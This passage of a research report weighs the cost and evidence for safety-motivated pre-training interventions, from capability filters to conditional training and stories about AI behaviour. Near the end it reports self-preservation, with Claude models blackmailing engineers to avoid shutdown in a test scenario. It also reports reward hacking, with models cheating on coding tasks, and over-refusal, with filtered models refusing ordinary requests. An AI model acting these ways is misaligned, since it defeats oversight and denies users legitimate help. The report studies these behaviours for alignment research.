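Here d is the length of the lists. Scores in the test run soon passed 1,000, a level that usually leads to instability. To fix this, the team checked the highest score, S, in each attention head after every update. If S was above 100, they shrank the parameters that produce the queries and keys, in most cases multiplying both by √(100/S). For a score of 1,000, this factor is about 0.32, which brings the score back to 100. In the full run, the highest scores stayed at this limit for a while and settled down only after about 30% of training. The loss curve had no spikes in 15.5 trillion tokens.

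The Kimi episode also shows that changes that work well separately can conflict, in this case the optimiser, the attention design and a common method of keeping attention scores under control. That method is to normalise the queries and keys. The team couldn't use it because Kimi K2 has a memory-saving form of attention that never fully computes the keys when the finished model runs.

Such conflicts become harder to rule out as developers make more changes. Ten changes form 45 pairs that could interact, an eleventh adds ten more, and no developer tests every pair at full size.

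Software faults can be harder to notice than spikes because the loss may keep falling as usual. This could happen in token-level filtering with loss masking, where the number of tokens that count towards the loss varies from batch to batch. Suppose one processor has 1,000 tokens that count and another has only 100, because most of its text is about medicine and is masked. The software should add up the losses and divide by 1,100. If it instead averages the loss on each processor and then averages the two results, each of the 100 tokens gets ten times as much weight as each of the 1,000. The model would then train hardest on the harmless words around the medical content the developer wanted it to ignore. The run would not crash, and the developer might find the fault only by checking the code or comparing the model with another one.

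A bad data mixture is just as hard to notice. Some parts of the mixture may be too small, or the model may see the same text too often. To measure how much the handling of the same material can matter, Kimi K2's developers trained an early version of the model on encyclopedia text in three ways and tested it on short factual questions. It answered 23.8% correctly after ten passes through the original text, 27.4% after ten passes through a rewritten version, and 28.9% after a single pass through ten different rewritten versions.

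Those five points matter for filtering because a filter removes good text from a limited supply. The developer then has to fill the gap by repeating other text, finding more, or having a language model rewrite what is left. A poor choice could do more harm than the filter itself, and test results would make filtering look like the cause.

The training loss wouldn't show this either, because filtering changes the text the developer measures it on. Suppose 5% of the tokens are difficult scientific text with a loss of 2.5, and the rest have a loss of 1.5. The average is 1.55. Removing the difficult text lowers it to 1.50, an apparent improvement of 3%, even if the model predicts the remaining tokens no better than before. To compare a filtered run with an earlier one, a developer has to measure both on the same held-out text, including text on subjects closely related to the one it removed.

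### Developers already change the data every time

A supporter of filtering could fairly object that these problems aren't unique to filtering. Developers change their data in every generation and accept the risk. For Kimi K2, Moonshot added rewritten text to the training data, which it hadn't done for the previous Kimi model. It also changed the design it followed, that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, by using 384 expert modules instead of 256 and half as many attention heads. Leaving out 1% of web documents looks like a minor change compared with these.

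For whole-document filtering, this objection is largely right. A document filter doesn't change the optimiser or the network, so it can't directly cause the kind of instability that Moonshot found. Any change to the data can introduce software bugs or get the proportions of the mixture wrong, but developers already have ways of catching these mistakes. They also reduce the risk by trying changes on smaller runs first.

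Some safety methods change the training procedure itself. Loss masking changes how the software calculates the loss. Gradient routing goes further by controlling which parameters each batch can change, and Shilov and colleagues tested it only on small models. A frontier developer would have to make it work across thousands of processors, with an optimiser and a network design that the researchers never tried. I expect the engineering risk to be much greater than for a document filter, although nobody has published a test at that scale.

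Even a document filter adds some risks that an ordinary data change doesn't. If a developer filters its web pages and then has a language model rewrite them, the rewriting model can put back facts the filter removed, because it probably learned the subject from unfiltered data. Moonshot checks that each rewritten passage keeps the meaning of the original, which should limit this. A developer would still need to filter again after rewriting, but rewriting also changes the style of a text, and a classifier trained on scientific papers may not recognise the same content in study notes.

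The developer also finds out late whether the filter has worked. General ability improves throughout a run, so engineers can compare each checkpoint with what they expected. Specialised knowledge appears later, so the developer may have spent much of the run's budget before the filter's effect is clear.

The most important difference between a capability filter and an ordinary data change is that the filter is meant to make the model worse at something. Developers normally adopt a new data mixture because tests suggest it will improve the model, and that expected improvement justifies some risk. Even a filter that works perfectly adds nothing a customer would pay for, so even a small chance of wider damage counts against it. An engineer choosing changes for the next run could therefore reject a filter without thinking it especially risky.

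Developers do give up some quality when they get something in return. *Kimi K2* reports that doubling the number of attention heads would have lowered loss by 0.5% to 1.2%. The team decided against it because it would have increased the computation needed to run the model on long texts by 83%. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, as in the earlier medical text example, getting the same improvement from more training would have taken 10% to 27% more compute. On a $560 million run, the extra compute would cost roughly $60 million to $150 million.

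Compared with that, the measured effect of filters on general ability is small. Making up even the 5% penalty on general knowledge that Shilov and colleagues measured for gradient routing would cost only about $30 million on the same run. So developers can tolerate losses of this size. But Moonshot got a cheaper product in exchange, whereas most of the benefit of a filter goes to people outside the company.

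The expected loss from a serious failure could still exceed these sums. If a filter added a 1% chance of having to repeat the run, the expected loss would be $5.6 million in compute and about a day and a half of delay. At 10%, it would be $56 million and two weeks, a third of the delay that Amodei called very substantial. For a document filter tested beforehand, 1% seems more realistic than 10%, because most mistakes wouldn't force a repeat. But no developer has published results comparing filtered and unfiltered runs at frontier scale, so no public evidence would prove an engineer wrong for believing the higher figure.

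## What performance evidence would a developer need, and can small runs supply it?

No frontier developer seems to have published the result that a change to pre-training must achieve before it goes into the main run. In practice, developers test the change by training small models, in what are called proxy runs, and judge whether the result will hold for a large one. Proxy runs need little compute and can reveal when a filter does serious damage, but they can't yet show that a frontier model would lose less than about one point on a benchmark, especially in subjects close to the filtered one.

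### How developers test a change

Reflection AI comes closest to a published rule. It tests every change to Beam's recipe on increasingly large models and looks at how the gain in compute efficiency changes with size. For mid-training, it tested individual data sources on smaller models and shorter runs. Half the text in each test came from the new source and half from the mixture used in the previous large run. This makes a new source's effect easy to see, but a filter removes only a little text from the whole mixture, so its effect in a small run is much fainter.

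Moonshot AI chose the data mixture for Kimi K3, its 2026 successor to Kimi K2, by comparing versions on smaller models. Some developers also do larger pilot runs. *No Second Run* (2026) describes two, stopped at 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens before the main run began. The team judged the recipe partly by how much the model could still gain from post-training, because that gain can keep growing after the base model's scores level off. They then changed the proportions of web pages, code, mathematics, books and papers for the main run.

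Developers often call a series of growing proxy runs a ladder. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, describe a typical way to use one:

1. Train models of several sizes on each version of the data, with the same number of tokens per parameter.
2. For each version, fit a curve to the final losses, L(C) = A / C^α + E. Here C is compute and E is the floor, the loss that no amount of compute would remove.
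3. Fit a second, S-shaped curve that turns loss into benchmark accuracy.
4. Extend both curves to the compute of the large run and compare the predictions.

Many developers skip the curves and choose whichever data does best at one small size.

Changes that affect only the speed of training are much easier to check. *ATTUNE* (2026) describes a system that looks for faster ways to run the same training job. It checks each change by comparing the loss at the first training step, which legitimate changes moved by less than 2%. The system rejects any change to the data because that would train a different model. A data filter can only be properly tested by evaluating the trained model.

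Outsiders also see few of the tests that went badly. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) says that published research shows only what worked and leaves out the loss spikes and late-night debugging.

### Why "no significant drop" isn't enough

Papers on filtering often report that it caused no significant drop in general ability, as Chen and colleagues did for prose, code and MMLU. This means only that the test didn't detect a drop. Suppose two models each answer 14,000 questions, about as many as MMLU contains, and get about 80% right. If researchers treat the two scores as independent, then:

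standard error of the difference = √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 14,000) ≈ 0.48 points

95% interval = ±1.96 × 0.48 ≈ ±0.9 points

If the filtered model scored 0.8 points lower, the true difference could plausibly range from a 0.1-point gain to a 1.7-point loss. Researchers would correctly report no significant drop, but a developer couldn't rule out a loss that its customers would notice. A smaller benchmark would make it even easier to find no significant drop.

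Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper or safer drug works about as well as the standard one. They use a non-inferiority test, which assumes that the new treatment is worse until the data show otherwise. A developer would first fix a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss it is willing to accept. The filter passes only if

observed drop + 1.645 × standard error < margin

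With the factor 1.645, a filter whose true performance drop equals the margin has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the margin is one point and the standard error is as above, a filter needs an observed drop below 0.21 points to pass. A filter that caused no drop would pass only about two times in three.

Comparing the two models question by question makes the test much more precise. Both models answer the same questions, so most of the luck in how the questions were chosen affects them equally. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong add to the uncertainty. If those make up 10% of the total, the standard error of the difference falls to √(0.10 / 14,000), or about 0.27 percentage points.

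Repeating training runs usually makes the answer less certain, because it reveals a source of error that a single pair of runs hides. Two models trained on identical data score differently if they start from different random seeds, which set the initial parameters and the order of the text. Magnusson and colleagues found that the standard deviation between such runs could reach 2 points on most benchmarks for some versions of the data. In *ATTUNE*, a standard software check that compares the loss curves of two runs rejected 151 of 702 pairs that had used the same recipe.

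The table shows how this affects the test when the margin is one point. It assumes a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, much less than the highest figure in *DataDecide*.

| Design | Standard error (points) | Observed drop must be below | Chance that a harmless filter passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions, run-to-run noise ignored | 0.48 | 0.21 | 67% |
| Paired questions, run-to-run noise ignored | 0.27 | 0.56 | 98% |
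| Paired questions, one run of each kind | 0.76 | −0.24 | 37% |
| Paired questions, six runs of each kind | 0.39 | 0.35 | 82% |

With only one filtered run and one unfiltered run, the filter would pass only if the filtered model scored higher. If the standard deviation between runs were 2 points, the developer would need about 90 filtered and 90 unfiltered runs for a harmless filter to have an 80% chance of passing. Nobody can repeat a frontier run even six times, so this part of the evidence has to come from proxy runs.

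Some of the noise is easy to remove. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that one model's score on a science benchmark varied over a range of 1.7 points across its last 30 training checkpoints. Averaging several checkpoints made predictions more reliable and needed no extra training. Measures based on probability also gave better results than counting right answers.

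Benchmarks have the fewest questions on the subjects that filtering is most likely to damage. MMLU averages about 250 questions per subject. At 80% accuracy, the 95% interval for the difference between two models on one subject is about ±7 points, or ±4 if their answers are paired by question. Ruling out a one-point loss in biology would take around 6,200 biology questions, even with pairing and no noise between runs.

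### What a loss is worth

A developer can't easily weigh a benchmark score against a budget. It can instead ask how much extra compute would win back the performance that a change loses, which is the change's compute-equivalent cost. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss fell roughly as compute to the power −0.05. By that rule, making up for a 1% rise in loss takes

1.01^(1/0.05) = 1.01^20 ≈ 1.22

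times as much compute, or 22% more. For the $560 million run priced earlier, that is about $120 million.

Kaplan's rule implies that loss would approach zero with enough compute. It can't, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularised a formula with a floor:

loss = E + A / parameters^a + B / tokens^b

If a developer splits its compute optimally between parameters and tokens, the loss above the floor is proportional to compute raised to the power −ab/(a + b). Hoffmann's fit put the floor at about 1.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28, which gives a power of about −0.15. This is a much steeper fall than Kaplan's, but it applies only to the loss above the floor.

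The next table gives the extra compute needed, and its price, under both formulas.

| Rise in loss | Kaplan's rule | Floor of 1.7, current loss 2.0 | Floor of 1.7, current loss 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% ($11 million) | 4.5% ($25 million) | 13% ($71 million) |
| 1% | 22% ($120 million) | 54% ($300 million) | 200% ($1.1 billion) |

If loss has a floor, the same rise in loss takes more compute to offset as models improve. At a loss of 1.8, a 1% rise equals almost a fifth of the remaining gap between the model's loss and the floor. A developer willing to use 2% more compute for safety could accept a 0.1% rise in loss under Kaplan's rule, but less than 0.02% in the last column.

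These figures depend heavily on the floor, which small runs estimate badly. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the curve to several different samples of 128 runs, using models of 4 million to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well for models of about those sizes, but their floors varied widely. A developer could therefore know the rise in loss quite precisely and still not know these figures to within a factor of five.

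Predictions of the loss itself are more accurate, but not accurate enough to evaluate a narrow filter. *ArchSpace* (2026) fitted a scaling law to short runs and used it to predict the loss of runs with about 13 times as many tokens per parameter. Every prediction for one family of models was too high, by about 1% on average. By Kaplan's rule, an error of that size is equivalent to a 22% difference in compute. Much of the error would cancel out in a comparison of two similar data sets, since both predictions would be too high. But the effect of removing 1% of the documents could be far smaller than the remaining error.

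### How well small runs predict large ones

*DataDecide* is the most direct test of proxy runs for choosing data. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, using 25 versions of the training data, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. They checked how often the better of two data sets at a small model size was also better at the largest size. At 150 million parameters, this was true about 80% of the time. Eight methods of fitting and extending curves were no more accurate at predicting the better data set for the compute they used.

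The 80% figure probably overstates how well proxy runs would judge a narrow filter. The 25 versions differed a great deal, and some left out all the code or kept only the top few percent of web pages. With a narrow filter, the filtered and unfiltered data would be nearly identical, so small models would be more likely to rank them wrongly. Heineman and colleagues found that small models chose more reliably on benchmarks where the gap between models' scores was large relative to how much each score varied late in training. This ratio accounted for about 63% of the differences between benchmarks in how often small models picked the right data.

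When two good data sets perform almost equally well, a developer loses little by picking the worse one. For a safety filter, the developer needs an upper limit on the performance loss, which a ranking of data sets doesn't provide. Curves predict scores, but Heineman and colleagues found errors of 2–3% on MMLU and three other benchmarks when they predicted the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. On a score of 80, that is 1.6 to 2.4 points, which is more than a one-point margin.

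The jump in scale was also modest. The largest *DataDecide* models took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP each, and the frontier run assumed earlier would take about 800,000 times as much. A proxy run with 1% of the frontier run's compute would reduce the jump to a hundredfold, but few people outside the largest companies could afford it.

Some abilities don't follow a smooth curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 benchmark tasks and found predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, performance fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend.

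They also found that the choice of held-out text could change which training data looked better. One training set seemed to produce better reading comprehension than another when they measured loss on web pages, but the order reversed when they measured it on code. A developer testing a biology filter could get a similar reversal by measuring loss on news articles in one test and on journal papers in another, so it should choose the text before seeing any results.

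Training every model with the same settings can also distort a comparison, because the best settings depend on the data. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a popular web data set with a version from which more duplicates had been removed. A slight increase in the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, changed which version performed better. The same effect could make a harmless filter appear to reduce performance, or hide real damage.

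The proposed remedy is to train the proxy models with a learning rate at least 30 times smaller than usual. Across 23 versions of the data, the ranking from a 125-million-parameter model then almost matched the ranking from carefully tuned models with 1 billion parameters (a rank correlation above 0.95). This method predicts which data set gives the lower loss, but it provides little evidence about the size of the difference or about biology in particular.

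Lourie and Cho (2026) are more optimistic about small models, provided that researchers tune them thoroughly. The scaling law was invisible or too noisy to use with only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, but it was accurate with 256. Such a search is feasible because one run of a 1-billion-parameter model uses as much compute as 65,536 runs of a 4-million-parameter model.

However, Lourie and colleagues limit this advice to changes in the model, such as a new network design. When the training data stay the same, two models with equal loss tend to have equal abilities, so researchers can compare designs by loss alone. This no longer holds when the data change. A filter that removes 1% of the text probably leaves the data on history and programming mostly intact, but it changes the data on biology the most.

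Even when training settings differ only slightly, the model with the lowest loss may not be the most capable. In *ArchSpace*, all the final pre-training losses were within 1% of the lowest, but the recipe with the lowest loss didn't have the highest benchmark score. Some recipes also looked better for most of the run but ended up worse, because the learning rate falls at the end of training and some recipes gain more from this than others. Engineers who stop a test early can therefore choose the wrong recipe.

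### When throwing text away costs more than it gains

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* seems to make a much stronger case against filters. Mohri, with John Duchi and Tatsunori Hashimoto, studied the filtering of web text and concluded that, with enough compute, "the best data filter is no data filter".

The researchers couldn't train on the whole of Common Crawl, so they drew random samples, or pools, of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from a 240-trillion-token version of the archive and applied ordinary quality filters to them. They then trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered text, repeating it as often as each run required. Their main measure was the average loss on three other collections of text: ordinary web pages, educational pages and synthetic articles.

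On the smallest pool, they compared five filters:

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages without many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these filters and several similar ones | 13% |
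| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that also pass deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

The 15-million-parameter model performed worse when trained on the unfiltered pool than on data from any of the first four filters, and the gap showed no sign of closing even after 100 billion tokens. Given enough training, models with 330 million parameters or more performed better when trained on the unfiltered pool than on data from any of the five filters, and larger models reached this point sooner. The best result came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool.

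The amount of training required before unfiltered text outperforms filtered text grows faster than the pool. On larger pools, Mohri and his colleagues tested only RefinedWeb. With the 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text outperformed it after about one pass through the 670-million-token pool, about three passes through 2 billion tokens, and about ten through 10 billion, so a pool 15 times as large took about 150 times as much training. With an 80-million-parameter model, unfiltered text never outperformed it on the largest pool.

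To estimate where the two would cross for the full 240 trillion tokens, they fitted two scaling laws, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes through the data. Both put the crossing point near 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP they give as the best estimate for today's largest runs, and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. The 10³⁰ figure is at best a rough guide, because the full archive is 24,000 times as large as their largest pool, and Lourie and Cho (2026) found that small-scale laws held across one order of magnitude but became unreliable beyond that.

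Unfiltered text performs better because it runs out more slowly. If a filter keeps only 2% of the text, a large model must train on the same pages repeatedly, while the discarded pages still contain something new. Bad text seems to do large models little harm, perhaps because they have enough capacity to learn it separately from good text. False text would do harm, but it appears to be rare. The team used a language model to check web pages against MMLU questions on four subjects, and pages supporting the right answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by at least ten to one.

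The five filters in these experiments removed between half and 98% of the tokens, whereas a narrow safety filter aimed at weapons might remove 1%. Losing that 1% would harm general ability about as much as training for 1% less time, and only if the developer couldn't find other text to replace it. The paper also measured only general loss, and evidence that the removed text was useful doesn't count against a filter meant to remove a capability.

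The paper does contain a warning about broader filters, including any that remove much of the biology text. A test on the 15-million-parameter model alone would have favoured four of the filters, but tests on the larger models reversed that result. A small model may lack the capacity to use the text a filter removes, so the loss in performance can appear only in larger models. Developers therefore have good reason to test a filter at several model sizes and check whether the loss grows.

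If developers do stop filtering for quality, safety filters will have to screen the badly written pages that quality filters now discard, some of which may contain dangerous information. However, the experiments leave out several features of real training, including mixture-of-experts models, data chosen for different stages, and post-training.

### What a convincing case would contain

A developer would need evidence that the filtered model is clearly worse at the target capability and that it passes a non-inferiority test on everything else, which means showing that any loss is smaller than a preset margin. The developer should choose the margins, held-out texts and benchmarks before training anything.

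The tests should cover at least three well-separated model sizes, with several seeds at the smaller ones and separate tuning for filtered and unfiltered data. At each size, the developer would work out how much filtering lowers performance on general text and on each neighbouring subject, expressed as an equivalent reduction in training compute. A performance drop that stays flat or shrinks as models grow would be much more reassuring than a small drop at one size. Testing more than one strength of filter would also help, because a drop that grows steadily with the amount of data removed is less likely to be noise.

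A developer would need to set a separate margin for each neighbouring subject. If it makes a biology filter, it could accept a drop of three points in virology but only half a point in genetics, depending on its customers. It would need thousands of new questions in each subject, or measurements of the model's loss on recent papers, which are cheaper and less noisy. The questions should include the virology and medical genetics that earlier studies left out.

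The developer also needs to test practical work with agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. These are slow to write and run, so there are usually few of them. With 200 tasks, if exactly one of the two models succeeds on 30% of them, the 95% interval for the difference in success rates is still ±7.6 points. A test of this size could therefore rule out a large loss but not a small one.

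Small models can't do such tasks at all, so the largest proxy run has to be big. At 1% of the frontier run's compute, it would use 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1.5 times as much as Beam's pre-training. That should be enough to produce a capable agent after post-training.

The comparison should also include post-training, since customers never use the base model. Post-training could repair some of the damage if it reteaches the missing biology, or worsen it if it relies on facts the model lacks. *No Second Run* shows that developers can include this check in a pilot run. Both versions need the same post-training, and an evaluation by biologists who don't know which version they are using would be more useful than another benchmark.

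Even with all this, the real run would be a hundred times larger than the largest test. As a fallback, the developer would store the removed documents, predict in advance the loss on biology text at several points in the main run, and decide how much worse than predicted the loss would have to be before it put some of the text back. This turns an unlikely but very expensive failure into a smaller, planned expense. The predictions have to allow for the learning rate, because comparisons made partway through a run can be misleading.

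At the price used earlier, the pre-training runs for such a study would cost about $19 million:

| Size of each run (share of frontier compute) | Number of runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 20 | $1.1 million |
| 0.1% | 12 | $6.7 million |
| 1% | 2 | $11 million |

Tuning, post-training and new tests would add to the $19 million, but that sum is about 3% of the cost of the frontier run. Anthropic spent as much on computing and infrastructure roughly every nine hours in the first half of 2026. For a company of that size, the scarce resources are engineers' time and processor time.

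Outside researchers have enough compute only for the smallest runs. Mohri and his colleagues used a little over 20,000 processor-hours for all their experiments, which a well-funded university group could obtain. Each run in the table's first row would take about twice as much compute as training one *Deep Ignorance* model, and each run in the last row more than 200 times as much. Lack of compute had already delayed the scaling study that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research wanted to do. O'Brien hoped it could start in 2026, perhaps not until the second half, and said he would be delighted if Anthropic published such a study itself.

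## Do interventions aimed at behaviour rather than knowledge face the same barriers?

Interventions that shape how a model tends to act face some of the same barriers, but they remove little scientific knowledge, and developers can apply some of them late in training, when mistakes are easier to correct. The biggest barrier is instead a lack of good evidence that the effect survives post-training and carries over to real work. Experiments on small models report large improvements, but in two tests on more capable models, the effect mostly faded or a few contrary examples reversed it.

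### Marking text as good or bad

Conditional training keeps unwanted text in the training data but labels it. Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested the idea, which works like this:

1. A scoring program rates each passage by how well it fits people's preferences, for example by how little abuse it contains.
2. Passages that score well get a "good" tag and the rest get a "bad" tag.
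3. The model trains on all of it, and so learns how text continues after each tag.
4. When the model is in use, the developer puts the good tag in front of the prompt.

The model learns p(next token | earlier tokens, tag) instead of p(next token | earlier tokens), so the developer can choose which kind of text to ask for. The model keeps what it learned from the bad text, which avoids the loss of knowledge that filtering causes. But anyone who runs the model themselves can leave out the good tag or use the bad one.

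The early evidence came from models of around 100 million parameters, which produced less toxic text than models that were only fine-tuned. Korbak's later thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), used hostile prompts to test models whose training introduced the tags at different times. Using the tags throughout pre-training always gave better results than using them only for the last 330 million tokens, and usually better than using them for the last 1.6 billion.

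Maini and colleagues combined tagging with filtering and rewriting in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Two classifiers scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5, and the team used the higher score. They rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3 as described earlier. They used pages scoring 4 or 5 to create dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why, then turned those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson. In the unsafe pages that remained, they inserted a warning tag at 5% of positions.

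The tag also helps when the model is writing. The software keeps several candidate continuations, checks how likely the model is to produce the warning tag after each one, and discards the half where the tag is most likely.

The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model complies with. Before any post-training, it was 44% for the standard model and 11% for the safety-trained one. Ordinary refusal training then brought it close to zero for both. The difference reappeared when the team fine-tuned the models on harmless school mathematics problems, which is known to weaken refusals. The table shows what each component contributed after this fine-tuning.

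| Training data | Attack success rate after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the pages with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe pages plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral articles | 20.0% |
| The same plus warning tags | about 8% |

Adding the same tag only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%, which is the paper's best evidence for adding it earlier. Scores on nine general benchmarks stayed about the same. The paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests, but its test on 300 such requests found none.

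These results would matter most to a developer that lets customers fine-tune its models or publishes their parameters. If nobody fine-tunes the model after its refusal training, the two versions look almost the same on these tests, so the developer can't see the benefit of the added expense.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* tested starting the interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of the training tokens. With ordinary text generation, the later starts often produced the most robust models. Starting at the beginning worked better when the software steered the output towards safety. A developer could therefore delay the decision until well into a run, but would still need safe text for the first part.

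### When removing bad examples backfires

Training only on the safest pages made the model easier to attack. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model never trained on harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The safe pages were also a smaller and different collection, so the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

Research on toxic text, such as insults and hate speech, supports their explanation. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trained models on increasing amounts of it. Models trained on more toxic text were better at recognising toxicity, and their internal activity separated it more cleanly from other features. They produced more toxic text at first, but post-training methods removed this tendency more easily. Too much toxic text, however, seemed to make the models harder to steer again. Longpre and colleagues (2024), whose work Rathi and Radford cite, also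 found that reducing unwanted content in pre-training can make it harder to teach a model the right refusals.

If the same were true of dangerous knowledge, a developer that filtered out virology could end up with a model that doesn't recognise a dangerous virology question. Rathi and Radford tested this with their medical filter. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions but answer everything else, then tested them on new questions.

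The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other requests notably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model did badly because it refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. This is a problem for developers because document filtering is the simplest method to adopt.

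Rathi and Radford attribute the difference between medical and toxicity filtering to what the model has to recognise. After medical filtering, a model can identify a medical question by the many words it was never trained to predict. Toxic text mostly uses words the model was trained to predict, so the model has to identify it by how those words are used, which it learns from examples.

The explanation fits another of their results, that the filtered models could tell medical text from other text nearly as well as the unfiltered model but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A filtered model can learn to refuse a whole subject missing from its training data, but probably not to refuse one part of it and discuss another. The objection from toxicity research is therefore strong against filters meant to improve a model's behaviour, but weaker against filters meant to remove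 its knowledge of a subject.

### Do stories about bad AI make bad AI?

The internet contains a great deal of writing about AI systems that lie, seize power or resist being switched off. A model trained on this writing may learn that AIs behave this way and then do so itself. This idea is called self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means acting against the intentions of the people the system is supposed to serve.

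Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled test, using four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They trained one on ordinary data. They trained another on data filtered with a blocklist, which flagged 9.3% of the pre-training documents and removed most discussion of AI. They trained the other two on the ordinary data plus about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, in which AI systems behaved badly in one case and well in the other.

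The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI is designing its successor and must decide whether to make it loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles, and the researchers had written synthetic documents about these questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

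| Training data | Misaligned answers, article questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding documents about well-behaved AI had a striking effect, even on questions that had no matching documents. The evidence that stories about badly behaved AI do harm is weaker. Each question had two options, so a model choosing at random would give 50% misaligned answers, and the ordinary model's 45% is close to chance. Adding billions of tokens about badly behaved AI raised that figure by only six percentage points on one set of questions and didn't change it on the other. Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, but the blocklist also removed neutral and favourable text, so the improvement can't be attributed to removing negative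 stories alone.

The advantage shrank in post-training but didn't disappear. After fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and training on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 9% for the model trained on stories of good behaviour. Even the model trained on bad behaviour ended up better than the ordinary one, which is broadly consistent with the toxicity research.

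In Tice and colleagues' tests, the method lowered average accuracy across seven benchmarks from 49% to 45%, and accuracy on physical common sense from 66% to 55%. These results are less reassuring than the team's claim that general ability suffers little. When the team added the documents only near the end of training, the average was 47%, but accuracy on MMLU fell from 53% to 47%. The document filters in *Deep Ignorance* caused smaller losses on both MMLU and physical common sense. Each version was trained only once, so some of the drop may be noise, and a better mixture might avoid it. Still, a developer considering this method couldn't assume that adding text is harmless.

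Anthropic has found support for the underlying idea in a much more capable model. In a test with a fictional scenario, some Claude models had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude 4's safety training was almost entirely conversations and didn't cover tasks where the model uses tools. They think the model fell back in those tasks on what pre-training had taught it about AI in dramatic stories. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

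### What survives post-training

OpenAI tried the synthetic documents from Tice and colleagues on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026 by a team led by Korbak, describes three versions of the model. One was trained on about 340 million tokens of stories about good AI, one on the same amount about bad AI, and one on neither. All three then went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training that could hide the stories' effect.

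On the multiple-choice questions that Tice and colleagues wrote, the versions ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together. In seven tests of chat behaviour, the good and bad stories mostly had the same effect, and both versions did as well as the untreated model or better. On one chat benchmark, the version trained on bad behaviour acted better than the one trained on good behaviour. In agentic tests, such as coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, average scores for the three versions didn't differ significantly.

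One possible explanation is that any text about alignment makes the subject more prominent in the model, and so easier for reinforcement learning to build on. If so, the topic of the stories matters more than their moral. The experiment doesn't show whether the effects would last longer if the text were added during pre-training, because OpenAI added its synthetic tokens after pre-training had finished, and used about 6% as many as Tice and colleagues did in their full treatment.

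Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for the point at which the effect fails. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading crews to voyages, either by picking the cheapest crew or by following a charter that shares out the work fairly. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens describing dispatchers that follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew is also the one the charter selects.

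When the motives later conflicted, this model followed the charter 90% of the time. The team then changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favour the cheaper crew over the charter's choice and repeated the fine-tuning. The rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the two versions described and endorsed the charter about equally often, so a developer that only talked to the model wouldn't have noticed the change.

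The documents did help with rules that the examples never demonstrated. When fine-tuning illustrated only five of the charter's seven clauses, training on the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%. In a 27-billion-parameter model, compliance rose only from 26% to 37%. The effect was also weaker when the team replaced fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In another model, when it answered without reasoning first, training on the documents then raised compliance with the charter by 8 points instead of 34.

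The experiment used an invented shipping office, which is very different from a real product. Most of the results come from single runs, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have better methods. But real post-training data is large and untidy, so a reward is much more likely to favour cutting corners occasionally than never, and in this experiment 2% was enough.

### How the barriers compare

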